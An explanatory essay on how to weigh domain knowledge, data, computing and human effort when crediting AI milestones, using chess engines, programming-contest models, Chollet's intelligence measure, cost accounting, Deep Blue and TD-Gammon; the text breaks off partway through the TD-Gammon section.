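# How to credit AI milestones given domain-specific engineering and team effort

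## What a milestone shows and what goes into it

A milestone in artificial intelligence is a publicly recognised first that people take as a sign of progress, such as a program beating a world champion, passing a set score on an examination, or solving a famous open problem. The builders may have put a great deal into the system, including expert knowledge of the task, data made for it, expensive hardware and years of skilled work. The problem of credit is whether these inputs should change what an observer concludes from the result. Taking them into account is an *adjustment*, and an adjustment that lowers the credit is a *discount*.

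### Two chess programs, one score

In February 2019 two chess programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, played 100 games against each other in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for programs only. Stockfish won ten games, Leela won nine, and the other 81 were draws. According to *TCEC14*, the official report on the event (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019), Leela led from game 49 until Stockfish won game 80, and another Stockfish win in game 85 settled the title.

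Both programs *search* a tree of possible continuations by trying out moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. The tree grows too fast for any machine to follow every line to the end of the game, so each program also needs an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives any position a number for how good it looks.

Stockfish's programmers wrote that rule themselves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, took apart a slightly earlier version and found the standard design of strong chess programs. People choose features of a position that chess players care about (material, pawn structure, the safety of the king, trapped pieces), each feature gets a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the value of a position $s$ is the weighted sum

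$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

where $\phi_1(s)$ might be the difference in pawns and $w_1$ what a pawn is worth. People also wrote many of the rules that steer the search towards some moves and away from others. All this is *domain knowledge*: facts, rules or strategies about one particular task that people put into a system. A system whose competence comes largely from such work is a *hand-engineered system*.

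Leela evaluated positions with a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by comparing the network's output with a target, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a huge number of times. Leela's developers used the method of AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and the rules of the game, and gets its examples from *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides, the procedure adjusts the network to predict the results and the better moves, and the improved network plays the next games. Leela is therefore a *learned system*, one whose competence comes largely from training on data or experience.

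Training a system can take far more computing power than running it. To train AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate practice games and another 64 to adjust the network, while the finished program played on a single machine with four. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and made up for this by focusing more selectively on promising lines. In the 2019 final, Stockfish ran on a 44-core server and Leela ran on two graphics cards, so there is no obvious sense in which they had equal computing power.

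The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which turns a gap between two ratings into an expected score:

$$\text{expected score of A} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 rating points gives 0.76, or about three wins in four games (counting a draw as half a win). A lead of 400 gives 0.91. The 2019 final score of 50.5 to 49.5 corresponds to a lead of three or four rating points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck over 100 games, so for practical purposes the programs were equally strong.

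### Three readings of the same result

The difference between them depends on what one wants to conclude from the score. People draw at least three conclusions from a milestone: that machines can now do the task, that AI methods have improved, and that the ability will transfer to other tasks.

If we only care about what a system achieved, the inputs hardly matter. A player who wants to check an opening gets much the same help from either program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a critique of how researchers test AI, Chollet (2019) grants that performance on a task is a good measure of success when the task is all one wants.

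Even here some inputs can matter, because "can do the task" leaves out the conditions under which the system did it. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggests speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, since what an algorithm can do on a home computer can differ from what it can do on the world's largest cluster. For example, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming competition, allows 50 submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o1-ioi, a language model OpenAI had specialised for the 2024 contest, scored 213 out of 600 under that limit, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the line for a gold medal. No human contestant was allowed that many submissions, so the extra submissions change what the system achieved as well as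 how it achieved it.

Judging whether methods have improved requires looking closely at the inputs. Brundage's basic idea is that, other things being equal, a performance that needed less human input, or less expert input, represents more progress. The qualification is important because human effort can also lift a system to a level that nothing had reached before, and that is progress too. On this view, Leela's narrow loss was more significant than Stockfish's narrow win, because programmers had been refining hand-written evaluation for decades and Leela had matched it by playing against itself. Later events partly support this view. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in August 2020 and removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in July 2023. But they kept a search full of hand-designed rules, and the combination has won every championship final since.

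Intuitions about people mislead us when we judge whether a machine's skill at one task will carry over to others. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, and will probably be good at learning other things. A machine may have acquired its skill in another way. Cohn makes a similar point about video games in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD. A system that its designers built for particular games may be no good at games in general, so one competition he describes gives entrants ten new games that only the organisers have seen.

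A method may carry over to a new task even when the finished system does not. Leela's chess network cannot play Go, and neither can Stockfish. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, but moving the method to a new game took little human work. It needed the game's rules, a way of encoding the board and the moves, and another training run. Stockfish's knowledge of pawn structure and king safety is useless in Go, so somebody would have to write a replacement. The *adaptation cost* is the human work, data and computing needed to move a system or method to a new task. *Generality* is the range of tasks that a system or method can handle without new task-specific work.

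Outsiders often care most about carry-over. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children. They have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Whether a benchmark measures the broader ability is a question of *construct validity*. In the definition that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes from psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intended it to measure.

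In one recent result, the same inputs count differently under each reading. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built a language-model system specifically for the 2026 IOI and ran it under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. That is an achievement regardless of how much special preparation went into it.

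Someone interested in methods will want to see the preparation itemised, and the same team did this for a smaller model on the 2025 problems:

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, single attempt | 130 |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 291 |
| With five rounds of submitting and correcting | 468 |

The gold threshold was 438.3 points. Another company's model had written the worked solutions, so part of the 150-point jump reflects ability that already existed elsewhere. Reinforcement learning added 11 points, and the final 177 came from generating many candidate programs while the system ran and using the contest's own scores to fix them.

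The smaller model's gains also carried over to other tests. It rose from 16.9% to 51.0% on problems from a university programming contest, and from 17.6% to 71.6% on a third test, without the correction rounds. Both tests are competitive programming, so gains are expected after training on material from 22,000 contest problems. They are weak evidence about how well the model would do other programming work, such as maintaining a bank's software.

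### The inputs

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists eight resources that AI systems commonly need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. Five broader headings cover most of what matters when judging milestones.

- Domain knowledge may sit in an evaluation function, in the choice of what a network gets to see, or in the rules for selecting answers. With language models it often sits in the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and passes on its actions.
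- Data are the examples a system learns from. Some exist already, like records of old chess games, and some the builders make or buy for the one task.
- Computing means both the hardware and how long it runs. Training and running need separate entries, since a system can be costly in one and cheap in the other.
- Team size and skill covers how many people worked on the system and how expert they were. A result that an amateur could reproduce differs from one that needs specialists for every new task.
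- Time is calendar time, including the failed experiments and the years of small refinements that a final report may leave out.

These headings overlap. An expert who labels ten thousand chess positions supplies data, knowledge and labour. One input can also replace another. Chollet argues that builders can increase a system's skill at a known task with either built-in knowledge or more training data, and that neither necessarily makes the system better at unfamiliar tasks. Learned systems, like hand-engineered ones, can contain domain knowledge. AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, and its designers matched the layout of the network to the grid of the board.

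Outsiders often cannot see the inputs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked what DeepMind had published about five versions of its board-game programs. For each one, they found a partial account of the built-in knowledge and rated hardware as relevant but unreported.

When developers reveal how much each part of a system contributes, the standard method is *ablation*, which removes one component and measures how far performance falls. For example, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate solutions per problem, and a hand-designed procedure grouped them, ranked them and picked 50 to submit. This earned the 213 points. Picking 50 at random would have earned 156 on average, so the hand-designed selection added 57 points.

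However, an ablation result holds only for the system in which it was measured. In the experiments of Ficek and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved the original small model by 3.2 percentage points on the 2025 IOI problems but improved the fine-tuned version by only 1.8, so its contribution can't be given as a single number. Ablation also can't measure some inputs, such as team size, because nobody reruns a five-year project with half the team.

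### Why the credit is in dispute

How we credit a milestone matters partly because it can affect funding. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that measures of progress affect how people see a field and where its resources go, and that a field rewarding only new records will put too much effort into them and too little into systems that are cheaper, easier to reproduce or more general. A funder who thinks a champion-beating program shows a better method may pay for more work on that method, while one who attributes the result to a large team and a large computer may not.

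Milestones can also shape what the public believes about AI. Chollet complains that laboratories staged widely publicised matches against top players and presented them as steps towards general intelligence. His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Observers can also underrate milestones, and a long-standing complaint is that people stop calling a task a test of intelligence once a machine can do it.

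The disagreement may matter most in practice for forecasts. Brundage notes that people who argue about AI and jobs rely on different and mostly unstated models of what drives progress. If one system is excellent at language and another at vision, it may still be impossible to combine them to replace a customer service worker who needs both. A forecaster who overestimates how much each milestone carries over to other tasks will expect that replacement too soon.

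Researchers also disagree about how much each input matters. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) compares measures of hardware and of human intellectual work, and finds that growth in computing has been the dominant factor, though human work also contributes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers on how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if each of five inputs had been halved. Respondents gave the falling cost of computing the largest effect, and researcher effort and better algorithms the smallest, but their answers were close enough that the paper treats them as evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates. It also warns that some respondents may have misread the question, because suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%. Someone who accepts the first finding will forecast AI mainly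 from the supply of chips, while someone persuaded by the survey will also consider the number of researchers, their data and who funds them.

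## Ways to account for effort, data and built-in knowledge

Anyone who believes that inputs matter still has to decide how much to lower the credit for a milestone, and knowing that the team was big isn't enough to decide that. Researchers have tried to make the adjustment explicit in three ways: adding up the resources used to build a system, comparing its skill with the data and built-in knowledge its builders gave it, and including limits on inputs in the milestone's definition before anyone attempts it.

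### Adding up the costs

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues take the perspective of people who will use an AI system or build on it. These people want high performance from few resources, and the paper lists eight kinds of resource. A later version of the framework, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, gives an example of each. For knowledge, the example is a spam filter whose user must specify how bad each kind of mistake is. For human manipulation, it is a robot that somebody has to recalibrate by hand. For time, it is a digital assistant that may need weeks of data before it can find a weekly pattern. The later version also adds two resources, the size of the finished model and the energy it uses.

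In the simplest case, the value of a system to a particular user is the benefit minus the costs:

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the system's performance, $B(\psi)$ is what that performance is worth to the user, $r_x$ is the amount of resource $x$, and $C_x(r_x)$ is what that amount costs. If a system is worth 100 units to a firm that spends 20 on data, 30 on computing and 40 on experts, the firm is left with 10. Another firm that can license the finished system for 25 is left with 75 from the same performance.

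In this scheme, hand-written knowledge lowers a system's value only as much as an equally expensive computer would. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues remark that people's judgments about which inputs to frown on, or even call cheating, seem subjective and depend mostly on what the inputs cost.

Costs also recur. Some early speech recognition systems needed one round of general training and then hours of customisation for every user, whereas later ones could do without the customisation. The framework therefore separates the cost of creating a system, $C$, from the cost $C^j$ of applying it to the $j$-th task or user:

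$$\text{total cost} = C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$$

Suppose a specialised approach takes 10 units of effort for every new task because people have to start again each time, while a general approach takes 60 units once and then 1 unit per task.

| Number of tasks | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 61 |
| 6 | 60 | 66 |
| 7 | 70 | 67 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 160 |

The general approach takes less total effort from the seventh task on, since $60 + n < 10n$ whenever $n$ is greater than 6.67. But a milestone usually concerns one task, and in the first row the general approach takes about six times as much effort. To give it any credit for generality, we have to guess how many other tasks people will use it for and how much effort each will take. The guess can matter a lot. If adapting the general approach really takes 5 units per task instead of 1, it doesn't take less total effort until the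 thirteenth task.

All this assumes that we can put a price on every resource. When we can't, we can still make a weaker comparison. One system *dominates* another if it performs at least as well on every measure, uses no more of any resource, and is better in at least one of these respects. The systems that no other system dominates form the *Pareto front*. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a new system as progress when it moves the front for some real group of users, either by performing better or by doing the same job with fewer resources.

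Results from *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering design, make it possible to try this out. The paper lists each system's average score out of 100 and the resources it used per task. The probes in the table are the agent's queries to the evaluation software.

| Model | Score | Probes | Minutes | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
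| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 25.4 | 119.7 | 23.2 | 0.178 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.7 | 23.4 | 91.9 | 10.5 | 0.115 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.5 | 25.0 | 119.7 | 20.0 | 0.210 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.2 | 7.9 | 120.0 | 14.5 | 0.247 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 15.1 | 13.7 | 90.1 | 31.9 | 0.352 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Opus dominates Sol because it scored slightly higher and used less of everything else. The difference in scores is far inside the margin of error, so Opus's real advantage is that it used less. None of the other four is dominated. GLM scored by far the lowest and used more probes and tokens than Gemini, but it stays on the front among these five because it finished about half an hour sooner than Gemini. If we split the score in two, Opus no longer dominates Sol, because Sol did better on the benchmark's reimplementation tasks, 39.9 to 34.7.

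The Pareto front gets less useful as we add dimensions. With only accuracy and running cost, it is fairly selective. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on it. With eight or ten resources, most systems will probably be best at something, which would put them on the front.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would also give some credit to a system that falls slightly short of the front if it is more flexible or works in a radically different way, because the dominant approach may stall. That seems reasonable to me as a rule for funding research, but somebody has to judge whether a system is different enough to qualify.

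### Comparing skill with what the builders supplied

Chollet wants to measure how well a system turns what it has been given into new skills. He distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers.

The difference shows up in programs for intelligence tests. ANALOGY, a program Evans wrote in the 1960s, solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in these tests. A developer who knows what the puzzles look like can work out a general solution and code it. The code may solve puzzles it has never processed, which is system-centric generalisation. But if we treat the developer as part of the system, the puzzles are much less novel, and Chollet concludes that in such cases the developers are the ones solving the test.

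His measure of intelligence builds on this idea. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill. Chollet defines the terms by imagining the shortest program that performs the task well enough and asking where the information in it could come from.

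- *Priors* are the share of that information already present in the system before training.
- *Experience* is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, in its developer-aware version, is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

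Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who has the untrained system needs only another 100 bits to write it. The priors are then 0.9. In symbols, with $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ for the length when $t$ is available as an input,

$$\text{priors} = \frac{H(\text{solution}) - H(\text{solution} \mid \text{untrained system})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

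Here are three invented systems that end up equally skilled at the same task:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learned from a huge number of examples | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learned from a few examples | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The hand-engineered system and the data-intensive one have the same low ratio, so learning alone does not raise a system's ratio. The third system has the same skill but a ratio nearly thirty times as high.

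Nobody can calculate these ratios for a real system, because priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and there is no general procedure for finding that length. To be certain that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without our being able to prove it. Any working program gives an upper limit on the shortest length, but priors depend on the difference between two lengths, and upper limits on both don't limit the difference. The remaining terms are skill, which we can estimate by testing, and the value of each task, which we have to choose.

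Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He advises holding the inputs roughly constant instead of measuring them. He says testers should compare systems with similar priors, list the knowledge that a test assumes, limit the practice material, and use tasks that the developers have not seen. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on these principles. Its coloured-grid puzzles each come with about three worked examples and assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He kept 200 of the puzzles private. A successor, ARC-AGI-3, accounts for efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system uses with a reference count (*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, 2026).

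*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This objection matters little for crediting milestones, because a measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills would be useful evidence about carry-over even if it didn't fully capture intelligence.

Chollet's measure and the cost framework can also give very different results for the same effort. Suppose a hundred researchers work for ten years and produce a short, general learning algorithm. The cost framework would record a thousand person-years, but Chollet's measure would count very little of that work, because his formula counts the information in the untrained system that is relevant to the task, regardless of how long people took to find it. He also says that built-in strategies for learning should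 not count against a system, because they are what he wants to measure.

He concedes that the line between a strategy for learning and knowledge about the world is subjective. AlphaZero's grid-shaped network, for example, could count as knowledge about board games or as a sensible way to learn about anything laid out in space. The size of the discount depends on which classification is used, and the formula doesn't include a way to choose between them.

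### Writing the conditions beforehand

A simpler approach is to announce which inputs are allowed and then see whether anyone succeeds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, and 32 of the descriptions go back, with minor edits, to a survey from 2016. Several of the descriptions limit the inputs:

| Task | Limit |
|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers on all Atari games | "using no game-specific knowledge" |
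| Beat novices on half of Atari games | 20 minutes of practice and no game-specific knowledge |
| Win at Go against top human players | No more training games than those players have had in their own careers |
| Play a randomly selected computer game as well as a novice | Under 10 minutes of play, but the system may train on other games |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | "without being given the form of the solution" |

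Such limits can turn an old achievement into an open problem. According to the survey's notes, an early learning system for Atari games had already beaten professional testers on 47% of them, but only after hundreds of hours of practice. It was therefore at least close to beating novices on half the games, and the 20-minute limit made the milestone hard. For Go, by the notes' estimates, DeepMind's AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. To meet the condition, a program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo did.

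If the conditions for a milestone are worded in advance, neither the builders nor the sceptics can choose how much to discount the achievement after seeing who won. But the people who write the conditions can't foresee every new kind of input. In 2016, "no game-specific knowledge" mainly excluded rules and features that programmers had written for a particular game. A language model trained on much of the web has probably processed strategy guides for Atari games, even though nobody supplied them for that purpose. One could defend reading the condition as covering any knowledge the system contains, which the model would probably fail, or as covering only what its builders added on purpose, which it could still pass.

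The conditions also allow a lot of human effort. In the survey, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year. Hundreds of engineers could therefore work on a single game, provided they kept knowledge of the game out of the system. The system must do other tasks, such as replicating a machine-learning paper, "without more input from humans", which restricts help during the task but allows any amount of preparation.

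Forecasting questions have to be stricter because somebody must eventually decide who was right. A well-known example on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A companion question sets harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine. A copy of the harder question on another site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the key condition as "a single unified software system".

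That phrase is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, one for each test. This condition on generality is fairly easy to check when the programs are plainly separate, but harder to apply to a language model that calls a calculator, or to a service that passes each request to one of several models. The weaker question also limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, though it permits other collections of mathematics problems. If a model was trained on billions of web pages, even its developers might struggle to show that they had complied with this limit.

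Someone therefore has to rule on the doubtful cases. Under the terms of the weaker question, as Our World in Data (2023) reproduced them, the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote. The terms also allow a "confident credible statement" from the developers in place of a demonstration. The judges may have little other evidence about hidden inputs such as training data.

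### Why human effort goes unreported

All three approaches depend on someone reporting the inputs, and the record on human effort is poor. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at 20 systems for playing Atari games and found no information on human manipulation for 18 of them, and none on hardware for any. The category of human manipulation also fits operating or teaching a system better than designing one. For DeepMind's Go programs, the paper measured it by the rating of the players a program had learned from, which leaves out the designers' work.

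Reporting on the cost of running systems has since improved a good deal. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, and its examples show why cost belongs next to accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on a benchmark at a total cost of $111 with one harness, the same score for $166 with a second, and 36.6% for $342 with a third. The tables list the time and money spent on the runs, but not the time spent writing the harnesses. Likewise, the costs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) are fees for using the models, which ranged from 8 cents to $32 per task on one programming benchmark.

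Unreported engineering hours can make a real difference to the score. *ReCreate* (2026), which describes hand-designed harnesses as labour-intensive, compared how many software issues the same model solved with different harnesses. The model solved 184 issues with at least one harness, but only 147 with the best single harness. Some of that gap may be luck, since a model given several attempts will solve more issues even with the same harness. Still, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a harness written for one benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs, so it would be useful to know how much work went into the specialised harness.

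Part of the explanation is surely that computing, unlike thinking, comes with a bill. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), which presents a platform for AI agents in chemical engineering, reports a cost of $255.31 for 63 agent sessions on one design project. That figure leaves out the session that coordinated the others, whose cost nobody recorded, as well as human expertise, infrastructure and independent review. The paper therefore warns against using its figures to compare the agents' productivity with an engineering team's.

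Hours are also hard to assign to one system. A researcher may spend a year on a technique that fails, then use what she learned in three later projects. It isn't clear how to compare an hour of her time with a beginner's. Counting the names on a paper doesn't help much, because it doesn't measure how long each person worked. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep staffing secret, and a team that wants its method to look efficient has little reason to disclose how much labour it took.

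The closest thing to a standard for reporting development effort comes from regulation. Some laws apply only to AI models whose development used more than a set amount of money or computing, so regulators need to know what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers file itemised reports that outsiders can audit. For each activity, such as preparing data or training, developers would describe its purpose, justify any estimates and show how they calculated the total.

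Their main concern is that a developer can make a project look cheap by counting only part of the work behind it. For example, a developer might train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*, and leave out the computing used to train the stronger model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excluded the computing used to train R1. The proposed rules would count that computing.

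The rules would exempt resources that were already freely available, which makes sense for a regulator because anyone can start from them. When judging a milestone, we should exclude the free model a team started from if we want to know what the team added, but include it if we want to know what the achievement required in total.

Despite this detail, Casper and colleagues define development so that it "does not encompass human labor". They do treat human-written data as a cost, so a worked solution bought from a contractor would apparently count, while the time of a salaried engineer who designed the harness would not. Their itemised report could be extended to include staff time. For judging milestones, the most useful extra entry would be the hours people spent on the particular task after choosing it as a target, listed separately from work on the general method. Even a rough estimate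 would help show how much of the task-specific work somebody would have to repeat for the next task.

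## Deep Blue, TD-Gammon and Watson

IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, built three of the best-known game-playing systems from before large neural networks dominated AI. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and by 1995 was nearly level with the best human players. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Watson won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The three systems shared a researcher but became competent in very different ways. Their histories also provide some evidence of what it takes to move each approach to another task.

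### Deep Blue and its builders

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. The machine was a 30-node IBM parallel computer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, which supplied most of its computing power, according to Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the system, report that the whole machine averaged 126 million a second in the longer searches of the match. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is roughly what it reached in quiet positions.

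The chips also held most of the chess knowledge. Deep Blue's evaluation function, like Stockfish's old one, added up weighted features. It had about 8,000 of them, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns around the king. The designers wanted every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of chess computers. The version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had about 6,400 features, and the team added more in response to problems in that match and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In hardware, a complicated evaluation took no longer than a simple one, but the first version of the chip took more than three years to finish.

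The Deep Blue team set most of the weights by hand. It used automatic methods twice, once to find features whose weights hardly mattered and once to adjust the weights for the pawns that shelter the king. For the pawn weights, TD-Gammon's author, Gerald Tesauro, used recorded grandmaster games and a training method he had developed for backgammon.

Grandmasters also prepared Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions. Benjamin compiled most of it, with help from three other grandmasters, and Deep Blue checked the positions in overnight runs. For positions outside the book, Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give moves bonuses, based partly on how often strong players had chosen them. If a move's bonus was large enough, Deep Blue could play it without searching. Campbell and colleagues credit the victory to a combination of the chips, the parallel computer, the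 search methods, the evaluation and the game database, but they don't divide the credit among them.

So many human contributions can make the intelligence seem to be the builders'. A paper at AAAI's 1997 workshop on the match, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, was titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" Even Murray Campbell, one of the builders, said there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. A passage quoting him in the mailing-list discussion *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* compares Deep Blue to a turbocharged expert system, a program that applies facts and rules collected from specialists.

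Days after the match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott defended Deep Blue in the New York Times. In the longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admits that the result surprised him, since he had told his students a year earlier that such a win was many years away. He also agrees that Deep Blue is too narrow to count as intelligent in the full sense, because it can't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it has just won. But he rejects the argument that it has no intelligence at all because it only searches "blindly" through millions of moves.

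McDermott replies that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron doesn't understand chess either. Grandmasters can't tell us much about their own methods, because they are unaware of most of what their brains do. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied. The right move would seem to her to just occur, but if we saw a computer laboriously checking the same 10,000 positions, we would call its search blind. He concludes that Deep Blue is "a 'little bit' intelligent", and that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

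This answers the complaint about blind search well, but not the complaint about the builders. Even if intelligence consists of mindless steps, we can still ask who worked out which steps to take. McDermott points out that chess masters could have read a log of Deep Blue's computations, and takes this as a sign that machine and master "speak the same language". But people had written their own concepts into the machine, which would also make the log readable.

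A better defense of Deep Blue is that none of its builders could have beaten Kasparov, and the grandmasters who helped them would have been heavy underdogs. The features described good positions, and the search found ways to reach them that the people who wrote the features would have missed. So its playing strength was more than its builders' own skill stored in a machine. That is enough to give Deep Blue full credit for the achievement, at least if using 480 special-purpose chips is allowed.

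Deep Blue's win is less impressive as an advance in methods. In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called it the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics would have if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing, producing some science but mainly very fast flies. Richard Sutton, who devised the learning method behind TD-Gammon, later used chess as evidence that search and computing power beat human knowledge, though Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge.

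Little of Deep Blue was useful after the match. Introducing an article on the match by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), the editors of a computing magazine reported that Simon and Munakata expected powerful applications to come out of it. The parallel computer was already a commercial product with many other uses. The chess chips had no other use, and IBM retired the machine without a third match. By 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program on an ordinary PC, could beat the next undisputed world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million positions a second. Later programs therefore didn't need the special hardware, though it seems to have brought the milestone forward by some years. Deep Blue's 8,000 features were no help in a game such as Go, a limitation people later cited when they called AlphaGo the more general system.

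### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board according to rolls of the dice, and can send an opponent's unprotected piece back to the start. Deep Blue's approach would not have worked for this game. There are 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so a program looking one turn ahead has to consider several hundred possibilities, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A strong program therefore has to judge positions well, and developers usually achieved this by working with human experts for years.

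Tesauro had already tried a version of this. His earlier program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned from recorded expert games. Besides the raw board, its input included hand-made features that encoded important expert concepts. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, playing at a strong intermediate level. For TD-Gammon he replaced the expert games with self-play, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the procedure:

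1. The program rolls the dice and lists the legal moves.
2. The network looks at the position each move would produce and estimates the chances of four outcomes, a normal or a double win for either side.
3. The program plays the move with the best expected result for the side whose turn it is.
4. The learning rule compares the new estimate with the previous one and changes the network slightly, so that the earlier estimate would have been closer to the later one.
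5. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate.

This is *temporal-difference learning*. For one output of the network, the change in its parameters $w$ after turn $t$ is

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at turn $t$, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the estimate at turn $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, a turn later, a 60% chance. The surprise is 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the rule pushes the 50% estimate up with full weight, the estimate before it with weight 0.7, the one before that with 0.49, and so on.

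At first the network was random, so its estimates were worthless and only the final results carried information. Those early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 to 60. The results gradually improved the estimates for positions near the end of a game, which then helped improve the estimates for earlier ones. After a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces, and after tens of thousands it had learned subtler ideas.

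### What the expert features added

Tesauro first gave the network only the number of pieces at each location. He calls these experiments "completely knowledge-free", meaning that the program had the rules but no built-in advice about good play. The best such network trained on 200,000 games of self-play and roughly equalled Neurogammon, which used both expert games and expert features.

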